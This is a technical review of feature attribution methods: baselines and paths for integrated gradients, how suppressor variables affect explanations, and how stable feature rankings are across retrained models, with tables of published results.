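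Following the track from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives exactly the same scores as crossing the field. Every position on the track is realistic, but the gradients there still include a part that points off the track, which training left undetermined. Removing that part requires projecting the gradients onto the track's direction as well as following a realistic path.

The choice of path matters only when features interact. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, every path between the same endpoints gives the same attribution. In the earlier product example, x₁ · x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature one half. A path that changes x₁ before x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0, because x₂ is still 0 while x₁ changes, and gives x₂ a score of 1. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, so changing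 the path can only move credit between features.

### Averaged baselines and generated paths

The simplest fix, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the real data. Each path then starts at a realistic input, and no single baseline determines the scores. But points midway along each straight path can still be unrealistic.

Other methods curve the path using a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images. Some compress the baseline and the input with an autoencoder, move between the compressed versions, and convert each step back into an image. Others use diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They run the generator backwards from the input to find the noise that would produce it, then integrate the slopes along the generator's route from that noise to the input.

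These methods change both the baseline and the path, so a better result does not show which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger also found problems in two earlier methods. One steered its paths with a predictor trained on the same measure used to evaluate it, yet it kept 96–99% of its best score with the steering switched off. The other averaged slopes without multiplying them by the steps between points, so its scores no longer satisfied completeness.

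### Generated paths against simple controls

Kavak and Wachinger separated the effects of baseline and path in a large experiment. They used 3,500 images from three collections (ImageNet photographs, pets and flowers), two types of classifier, and two generators. They started with the full generated path and then simplified it:

1. Keep the noise image that the generator found for each input, but connect it to the input by a straight line.
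2. Shuffle the noise images among the inputs, so that each input gets one that belongs to another picture.
3. Drop the generator and use a fresh image of random noise as the baseline.

They also compared two ways of using more computation: 16 straight paths from different noise images and 16 randomly varied paths from a single noise image.

The table gives averages for five of their nine measures. Deletion and insertion track the classifier's confidence as pixels are removed or added in order of their scores. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the total score of a random set of pixels predicts how far the output drops without them. The pointing game is the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen other class.

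| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| Generated path, flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
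| Generated path, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Straight path, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| 16 varied paths, one noise baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
| 16 straight paths, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

On all five measures, a single noise image did about as well as the flow model or better, and it beat the diffusion model. Averaging over 16 noise images did best, although it needs 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single path.

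The researchers also tested each simplification separately for every measure, image collection and classifier, which gave 48 comparisons per row.

| Change | Better | No difference detected | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path (flow model) | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straighten the path (diffusion model) | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Then shuffle the noise images (flow model) | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Then shuffle the noise images (diffusion model) | 17 | 28 | 3 |
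| Replace the generated path with one random noise baseline (flow model) | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Replace the generated path with one random noise baseline (diffusion model) | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Use 16 noise baselines instead of 16 paths from one | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The evidence against the diffusion model's curved paths is clear. The evidence is mixed for the flow model, because straightening its path made slightly more results worse than better, but six of the 13 that got worse came from a single measure. Still, the generator never gave a consistent advantage that would justify using it.

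Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the best method in this experiment evaluates the classifier almost entirely on off-distribution inputs. Unrealistic points on the path are therefore probably not the main reason that a black baseline gives poor maps. However, the measures may favour noise baselines, because the deletion and insertion tests replace pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is closer to the mid-grey average of the noise than to black.

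Kavak and Wachinger did not test paths through autoencoders, but *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included two methods that use them. Both methods and ordinary integrated gradients started from a black baseline, and each method's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score. Across nine combinations of dataset and classifier, the autoencoder paths never beat ordinary integrated gradients by more than about 0.01, and one fell 0.04 below it.

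Their own method, which also started from a black baseline, did better than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine cases, scoring 0.342 against 0.159 on ImageNet with one classifier, for example. It adds the broad structure of the picture first and the fine detail later. The shape of a path can therefore matter for images even if its realism does not. The method works by breaking a picture into simpler grids of pixels. A single row of a table has only one such component, so the path is a straight line, as in ordinary integrated gradients, and the method gives no advantage.

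### Paths through observed cases

Tables with categories pose a more basic problem, because values between two categories may not be valid inputs to the model. In the Parkinson's study, Niwarthana and colleagues used a network that converts each genetic variant, coded 0, 1 or 2, into an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. A value of 0.7 has no embedding, so integrated gradients can only follow a path between embeddings. A straight path changes all the variants at once and passes through combinations that nobody in the study has.

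Their alternative goes from one real person to another:

1. Link each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar variants.
2. Find the shortest chain of people from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline, to the patient.
3. Apply integrated gradients to each link in the chain and add up the scores.
4. Repeat this from several healthy people and average the results.

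The average length of the gradient was 2.81 on the straight path and 1.12 on the path through real people. The variation from step to step was almost ten times as large on the straight path. The two paths also ranked the variants very differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

To find out which ranking was better, the researchers simulated a disease with 30 known causal variants, using realistic genetic data. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02. With 2,000 training cases and variants that interacted, the path through real people scored 0.57 and the straight path scored 0.31. When each variant had a separate effect, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, which fits the rule that the choice of path matters only when features interact. Shapley values that filled in missing variants from real people did nearly as well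 as the path through real people when variants interacted, scoring 0.52. With only 200 cases, about the size of the real study, the scores with interactions fell to 0.19 for the path through real people and 0.11 for the straight path.

The results on real patients are harder to judge. Everyone in the chain has to match both the baseline and the patient on every variant where those two agree. The baseline and the patient agree on average on more than 1,000 of the 1,654 variants, so suitable people should be very rare among 217 participants. When there are none, the method uses the direct path, so the reported average of 4.1 links per chain is hard to reconcile with how rare suitable people should be. The simulated data, which have many more cases, are therefore better evidence for this method.

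### Causal paths

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses known causal links between features to divide the credit differently. The method needs a diagram of which features influence which others, and a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. When a feature changes along the path, the method credits its causes with the part of the change they predict and the feature itself with the rest.

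Suppose x₁ causes x₂, the best prediction of x₂ is 0.9x₁, and the model is f = x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), ordinary integrated gradients gives scores of (0, 1). The causal version gives (0.9, 0.1), because x₁ accounts for 0.9 of the change in x₂. The causal version divides credit differently, but it still evaluates the model along the same straight line, including at off-distribution inputs.

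The researchers compared the scores with true causal effects in simulated data. For features with no causes of their own, the rankings were almost perfect, slightly better than those of causal Shapley values and much faster to compute. The researchers gave the method the true causal relationships, which accounts for part of its advantage over ordinary integrated gradients. In real data from immune cells exposed to interferon, a signalling protein, the method was better than ordinary integrated gradients at finding the genes that regulate the response, but worse at finding those whose activity changed most.

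Removing or reversing arrows in the causal diagram lowered performance, but adding extra arrows did little harm. An unmeasured common cause also distorts the size of the scores. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as true to the data rather than to the model and advise against using it to debug a model.

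## Deciding whether a feature that only cancels noise deserves credit

Suppressors, which a model uses only to cancel noise in other features, can improve its predictions. Suppose a measurement x₁ mixes a signal s, which is the target, with a disturbance d, and a second measurement x₂ records the disturbance alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

f = x₁ − x₂ = s

Here s and d are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The function f recovers s exactly. Without x₂, the best linear prediction of s is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Yet x₂ is independent of s, so it cannot predict s on its own.

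Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal blood pressure for the patient's age. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives a similar example in which a lender's model may use age to correct other columns, even if age does not predict default.

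### Four attributions for one input

An input with s = 1 and d = −1 has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the output is 1. The average output is 0.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal replacement | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

With marginal replacement, the informative feature scores 0 because it happens to be at its mean, so the suppressor gets all the credit. Integrated gradients with the average input as its baseline gives the same result.

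With conditional replacement, knowing either x₁ = 0 or x₂ alone leaves the expected output at 0. Both are needed to determine the output, so they share the credit equally. If d were 1 instead of −1, the output would still be 1, but the marginal scores would be (2, −1) and the conditional scores (1, 0).

Keeping only the top-ranked features does not reliably remove suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the best classifier for two classes that differ only in x₁, where the suppressor x₂ has noise correlated with the noise in x₁. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the classifier's two weights are almost equal in size. In other cases, the weight on x₂ is more than twice the size of the weight on x₁.

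### The activation pattern

Stefan Haufe and others introduced the activation pattern in 2014 for linear models in brain imaging. It measures how strongly the model's output shows up in each feature:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(f)

In the example, Cov(s + d, s) = 1, Cov(d, s) = 0 and Var(s) = 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The model's weights describe how to combine the features to recover the signal, while the pattern describes which features contain it.

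The pattern gives one set of scores for the whole dataset, not separate scores for each input. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores. If a third column contained s plus independent noise, the model could give that column a weight of 0, but the column's pattern score would be 1.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whitening, which removes the correlation before training by replacing the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them. In the example, the whitened features closest to the originals are (2x₁ − x₂)/√5 and (3x₂ − x₁)/√5, and the model's weights for them are 0.89 and −0.45. The second feature now deserves its credit because it has a correlation of −0.45 with the signal, but its score describes a mixture of x₁ and x₂ rather than x₂ itself.

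### A linear test with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested attribution methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left. All pixels also contained correlated noise.

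The researchers trained logistic regressions and scored each attribution map by the probability that a random class-related pixel ranks above a random unrelated one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern came close to 1. In the example maps, permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, more credit than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

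The test favored the activation pattern. A pixel counts as important in the test if it varies with the class, and the pattern measures how each pixel varies with the model's estimate of the class. The more informative result is that the common methods identified class-related pixels poorly, even for a linear model.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. They generated images of 64 by 64 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, 40,000 for each combination of problem and background. There were four classification problems:

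- **Linear.** One class has a T in the top left, the other an L in the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative.** The positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving.** The T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **Matching.** Both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

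The background was white noise (independent pixels), smoothed noise, or a natural photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because pixels beside a shape share noise with the pixels under it. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to logistic regressions, plain neural networks and convolutional networks that reached at least 80% test accuracy. They measured the share of the total score that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

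Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, especially when the shapes moved. No method did best on every problem. Versions of the activation pattern for neural networks did well on the linear problem but worse when the shapes moved. On photographs, the maps for the plain network tended to highlight the background.

Suppressors may not explain the whole decline, because the researchers also adjusted the strength of the shapes for each background. In the moving problem, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 on white noise but 0.375 on smoothed noise. Only the matching problem used the same weight for both.

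Visual contrast also affects the results. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter that ignores the model beat nearly all the methods on the moving and matching problems. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, networks trained with the mark on half of each class had a reason to treat it as a suppressor. On pictures marked in the same way, they scored 0.886, only slightly above the 0.871 of networks trained without marks, and the attribution maps highlighted the mark for both. A high attribution score for an irrelevant pixel therefore does not prove that the model uses it to cancel noise.

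### Extending the pattern to nonlinear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed PatternLocal, which computes an activation pattern around a single input:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, as LIME does.
2. Apply this linear model to real training data, giving more weight to examples close to the input.
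3. Divide each feature's weighted covariance with the linear model's output by the output's variance, plus a constant that keeps the result stable.

One example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and a class that depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, and its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which usually gives the suppressor x₃ a nonzero score. PatternLocal gives scores proportional to (s₂, s₁, 0).

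The proof of this result uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so the result holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose s and d are normally distributed and the weights follow a normal curve around the input. If that curve has a standard deviation of 3, the pattern is (0.91, −0.09), and if it has a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is (0.67, −0.33). As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the pattern approaches (0.5, −0.5), which has the same proportions as the gradient. An analyst therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for the linear model to be accurate but large enough to show how the features are correlated.

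On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the matching and moving problems, although edge filters did as well or better when shapes moved over smoothed noise. A further experiment used small images from the matching problem and gradually changed the noise from white to smoothed. PatternLocal's performance stayed stable while every other method's got worse. This is better evidence that correlation causes the errors, because the experiment kept the strength of the shapes fixed.

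The comparison favoured PatternLocal in one respect, because it had four settings to tune while several competitors had none. The researchers tuned the methods to match the known answers on separate validation images, which analysts of real data can't do because they have no such answers.

The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 2,500 scans to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. They measured the earth mover's distance and the share of the total score that fell outside the lesions, first for complete maps and then for only the areas that scored above 0.9 on a scale up to 1. Lower values are better in every column.

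| Method | Distance, complete map | Share outside, complete map | Distance, top areas | Share outside, top areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal did better than LIME on all four measures, but integrated gradients did better than PatternLocal on three. This may be partly because PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of pixels, which did not line up exactly with the lesions. Integrated gradients' share outside the lesions also varied greatly between scans when only the highest-scoring areas were counted. Still, the results do not support the researchers' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

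### Must an important feature be related to the target?

These tests count any credit for a suppressor as a mistake. Haufe and colleagues defend this with what they call the statistical association property, which requires that a feature receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically related to the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both common versions of SHAP violate this property.

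Their main argument is that people already interpret the scores this way. For example, Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women, although the marker's normal level differs between them. A model that corrects for sex makes better diagnoses, but a doctor who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk. A doctor who knows that it doesn't might instead reject a good model.

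Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model really "uses" a suppressor. If the disturbance d rises by 1 in the real world, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1 and the output of f stays the same. That output is statistically independent of x₂. The same weights would mean something different if the features were independent, because each feature would then add its own information about the target.

The reply is that the function does depend on x₂, so an attribution that gives it zero misdescribes the model. An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows why this matters, although they use it to argue against crediting suppressors. A doctor tests patients for diabetes, but they have eaten breakfast:

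glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the others. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the average breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrates. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but it changes how the doctor should interpret the test. A patient with a glucose reading of 130 has about a 97% probability of diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrates, but a 0.2% probability after eating 90 grams.

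Suppose a software fault records every breakfast as zero. For a healthy patient with an average breakfast and a typical reading of 109, the predicted probability rises from less than 0.01% to 47%. An engineer relying on an attribution that gave breakfast no credit would have no reason to check that column.

The rule also handles interactions poorly. Neither coin flip in the earlier example would get credit, because neither is related to the target on its own. The matching problem in XAI-TRIS has the same structure, since each shape is light or dark equally often in both classes. Clark, Wilming and Haufe still count the shapes as important because they also accept features linked to the target by construction.

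With cc-Shapley, Martin and Haufe try to account for interactions between features without crediting suppressors. The method measures what a feature reveals about the target when the other features are set by intervention rather than just observed. Breakfast then scores zero, and glucose gets the credit for the improvement that comes from knowing about breakfast. In the two-feature example, the scores are (0.5, 0) if x₂ causes x₁. They no longer add up to the output of 1, so the method does not satisfy completeness. It also requires a correct causal diagram, which analysts often lack.

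Features that are related to the target can also act as suppressors. In another simulation, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index. On its own, a high body mass index was associated with more diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values linked it to less diabetes. At a given blood sugar level, a high body mass index is another explanation for the sugar, which makes diabetes less likely. cc-Shapley restored the positive association.

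### Debugging, discovery and advice

A developer who wants to know which inputs can break a model, or which columns are safe to delete, needs an attribution method that credits suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but consider it insufficient without information about the data.

An auditor looking for undesirable shortcuts needs that extra information. Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute, such as age, and the auditor has it removed because its score is high. The model's original output was independent of age, but the best linear replacement, x₁/2, has a correlation of 0.71 with age. Removing the column would make the model less accurate and create the dependence that the auditor wanted to prevent.

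For scientific discovery, the rule of Haufe and colleagues is usually the better guide, because a researcher who treated the negative score for carbohydrates as a finding might study whether large breakfasts protect against diabetes. But the suppressor deserves credit when a researcher is deciding what to measure, since recording breakfast improves the diagnosis.

Advice on what to change depends on whether the goal is to change the output or the real outcome. For the input (0, −1), the closest input with an output of 0 is (−0.5, −0.5), so a method that looks for the smallest change would recommend changing both features by the same amount. This changes the output if someone can edit the two numbers separately, but it does not change the signal s. Advice about real outcomes requires knowledge of causes, and a statistical relation to the target is not enough. In the breakfast example, glucose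 is strongly related to diabetes, but it is a result of the disease, so lowering it would not cure the patient.

An analyst can report each feature's attribution alongside a measure of its association with the target. A high attribution with no association suggests a suppressor or an interaction, which further tests can distinguish. This is practical for tables, where each column means the same thing in every row. It works less well for photographs, because the object can appear anywhere and a single pixel may have almost no association with the class.

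## Checking whether a ranking survives retraining

Organisations retrain their models as new data arrive, and a new model can rank the features differently even if it predicts just as well. When features are correlated, the data do little to determine how a model divides weight among them. One training run may give two near-identical columns weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next may give them 0.2 and 0.8. A ranking that puts the first column on top is then correct only for the first model.

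This happens in a widely used table of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements each. Two of the measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, describe the largest cell nuclei in each sample and have a correlation of 0.98. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models on this table with different random seeds and ranked the measurements by average absolute Shapley value. The two measurements had a flip rate of 48%, meaning nearly half the models put them in the opposite order to the rest.

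Each seed also changed which rows were in the test set, which exaggerates the effect of retraining. Of the 435 pairs of columns, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. With the training and test rows fixed, this fell to 23%.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties if retraining can reverse the order of a pair:

- **Faithful.** If a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
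- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness rule, under which scores add up to the change in output.

To prove this, suppose one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for the second model. But that model scores k higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting k first creates the same conflict with the first model.

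Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has verified the result. The proof does not use correlation, trees or Shapley values, so it applies to any attribution method. It is short because stability is defined so strictly that one fixed ranking has to suit every possible model. The theorem therefore does not show how often reversals happen in practice.

Statisticians call the existence of equally good but conflicting models the Rashomon effect. It always occurs when two features, j and k, are interchangeable in the data. Swapping these inputs in any model that scores j above k produces a model that is just as accurate on average but has the two scores exchanged. If the training procedure treats all columns alike, it produces each order equally often, so any fixed order disagrees with half the models.

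Real features are rarely interchangeable. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. If the differences are normally distributed, then

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The flip rate is 31% when Δ/σ is 0.5, 16% when it is 1, and 2% when it is 2. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It worked well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5, but below that it predicted an average flip rate of 40% and the actual rate was 18%.

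Correlation matters because it tends to increase σ. In one simulation, two features whose weights differed by 0.5 never flipped order at a correlation of 0.5, but the flip rate was 40% at a correlation of 0.9. These thresholds are rough, because another simulation in the same paper had no flips at a correlation of 0.9 once the weights differed by 0.2.

A ranking can be stable even when features are strongly correlated. In a table of real loans from LendingClub, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and the order never changed. A ranking can also be unstable without correlation, since two independent features with nearly equal scores can change places.

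### How unevenly a model divides the credit

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much more credit one feature in a correlated group gets than another. Unlike the proof, these estimates depend on assumptions (axioms) about how models use features.

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left. The researchers assume that the feature in the first split captures all the signal it shares with a correlated feature. The other feature then has only a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance left to contribute. They also assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The ratio between the two scores is then

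1/(1 − ρ²)

which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. However, a single split divides a feature into just two ranges, and for a normally distributed feature this captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. The corrected ratio is 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is about 0.6 for trees with one split. At a correlation of 0.9, this gives a ratio of about 2.

The researchers compared the original formula with the split counts of boosted models trained on simulated data.

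| Trees | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| One split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At strong correlations, the original formula overstates the imbalance by a factor of two or more. The correction works for trees with one split, but in deeper trees the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. The assumption about scores also holds only roughly. On the tumour data, the standard deviation of the score per split was 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6. Measuring the imbalance is therefore more reliable than calculating it from ρ.

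In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested whether building trees in sequence causes the instability. They compared a single boosted model of about 15,000 trees with an average over smaller, independent models that had about as many trees in total. At a feature correlation of 0.9, the mean rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for the large model and 0.977 for the averaged models. This supports their explanation, but the large model also predicted less accurately and was less stable even when the features were independent, so part of the gap must have another cause.

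Other kinds of model divide credit differently:

- **Lasso.** The analysis assumes that a lasso keeps one member of a correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. This is realistic for near-copies, but a lasso with a mild penalty will keep two weakly correlated features if both are useful.
- **Random forests.** The trees grow independently, so their arbitrary choices average out and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees increases. The order can still change, because a tiny difference decides which of two nearly equal scores is higher.
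- **Neural networks.** There is no general formula, because the division of credit depends on the architecture and the initial weights.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, which meant that at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the others about the pair.

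By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. When the researchers tried three model settings on eight of the datasets, between four and six were unstable.

Twenty models are too few to measure flip rates near 10% reliably. The chance that at least 3 of 20 models disagree about a pair is only 32% if the pair's true flip rate is 10%, 60% if it is 15%, and 79% if it is 20%. The researchers conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound.

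But chance can also make a dataset look unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one pair crossing it is enough for the dataset to count as unstable. With 20 such pairs, all independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one crosses it. This may explain part of the difference between narrow and wide tables. The survey shows that reversals are common, but 68% is neither a firm lower bound nor the share of feature pairs that are unstable.

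*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best small decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.71 for a diabetes table, 0.02 for a table called anneal, and −0.22 for a bank's records. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these values to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. The comparison shows that the ranking from one good model may be a poor guide to other good models, though it does not isolate the effect of correlation between features.

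### Neural networks, text and time series

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 neural networks on the tumour data, and 87% of the feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Some of these flips could have come from the Shapley software, which estimates scores from random samples. To check, they kept one network fixed and repeated the calculation 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, or 4% with larger samples, so most of the instability came from retraining.

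For text, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, and measured a word's importance by the average attention it received from the rest of the sentence. They trained the model five times to classify film reviews, and 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. The order of "not" and "bad" had a flip rate of 40%. With only five models, such figures depend on one or two of them. Adding random noise to the attention weights instead of retraining made 88% of pairs unstable, but this noise was much larger than the changes from ordinary training. Attention is also not a Shapley value, and the researchers consider these results preliminary.

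A test on newsgroup posts is more informative because it used boosted trees and Shapley values. Only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10% in the overall ranking, but the most important word changed between models for 60% of the individual posts. Explanations of single predictions can therefore be unstable even when the overall ranking is stable. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income columns, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of the rejected applicants.

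For time series, the researchers simulated five signals and calculated 30 features from them, such as moving averages. Of the feature pairs from the same signal, 27% were unstable. A signal and its five-step average had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 51%, about what chance would produce. But on average, pairs from the same signal flipped less often (9%) than pairs from unrelated signals (14%). For most pairs, having similar importance therefore seems to have mattered more than being correlated.

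### Testing a ranking

An analyst can test a ranking as follows:

1. Repeat the attribution several times on one model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that software which estimates Shapley values by sampling can highlight different features for the same model and input. If the scores vary at this stage, use larger samples.
2. Train at least five models with different seeds and compute the scores on the same rows each time.
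3. For each pair of features, calculate the difference between their scores in every model, and test whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.
4. If some pairs remain uncertain, train 25 or more models and average the scores.
5. Report any pair that is still uncertain as a tie, or report the correlated features as a group.

Changing the seed has no effect if training involves no randomness. The boosting software that Caraker and colleagues used produced the same model for all 50 seeds when every tree could use all rows and columns. In that case, the analyst should train each model on a different random sample of the rows.

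For the third step, the researchers use the statistic

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across M models. They treat a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96, although a standard t-test with only five models would require 2.78. A high Z shows which feature scores higher on average, but single models may still disagree. According to the flip-rate formula, a pair with a Z of 1.96 has a flip rate of about 19% if there are 5 models and 35% if there are 25. Anyone who plans to rely on a single model should therefore count the flips as well.

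The number of models needed depends on how close the scores are. For a 5% chance that the average has the wrong order, the requirement is

M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

This gives 11 models when Δ/σ is 0.5, but about 120 when it is 0.15, which is roughly the value for worst perimeter and worst area. The order of these two columns still had a flip rate of 30% after averaging over 25 models, so 25 is a starting point but may not be enough. The flip rate fell to zero at 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they probably had just one average, with no other to compare it with.

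Averaging scores across retrained models cannot reliably rank two equally important features. Their average scores get closer as the number of models grows, but which one is higher still depends on chance, so the analyst has to report a tie. Tied features do not always form separate groups, because A may tie with B and B with C while A is clearly above C.

A group's total score is often more stable than the scores of its members. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same total as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. To score a group, an analyst can add its members' scores in each row before taking absolute values, so that opposite contributions cancel.

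In their paper on gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues measured how much averaging helped, using the rank correlation between repeated runs. They compared the best of 30 tuned models, an average over 30 models that differed only in their seeds, and their own method, DASH. DASH trains 200 models with varied settings and averages up to 30 that are accurate but rely on different features.

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
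|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Simple averaging over seeds provides most of the benefit. The best single model could have different settings in each run, which probably made it less stable than it would have been with fixed settings.

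### Explaining the model in use

An average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model in use. Suppose a bank's model puts all its weight on the first of two near-identical columns, while the average over retrained models divides the credit equally. If a software fault corrupts the first column, the bank's model loses all its information, although a reader of the average would expect the second column to supply half of it. The order of features within a group may be arbitrary, but it still describes how the model in use works. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend recording that model's scores beside the average and marking the features whose order is unstable.

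Another option is to average the models' predictions and explain the combined model, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* recommends for estimating importance in the underlying data. Averaging predictions can cancel some of the individual models' errors, which remain if only the importance scores are averaged. Suppose two features are standardised and almost identical, and two models give them weights of (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Permutation importance is about twice the squared weight, so each feature's average score is 2.5. The combined model has weights of (0.5, 0.5), so each feature scores only 0.5.

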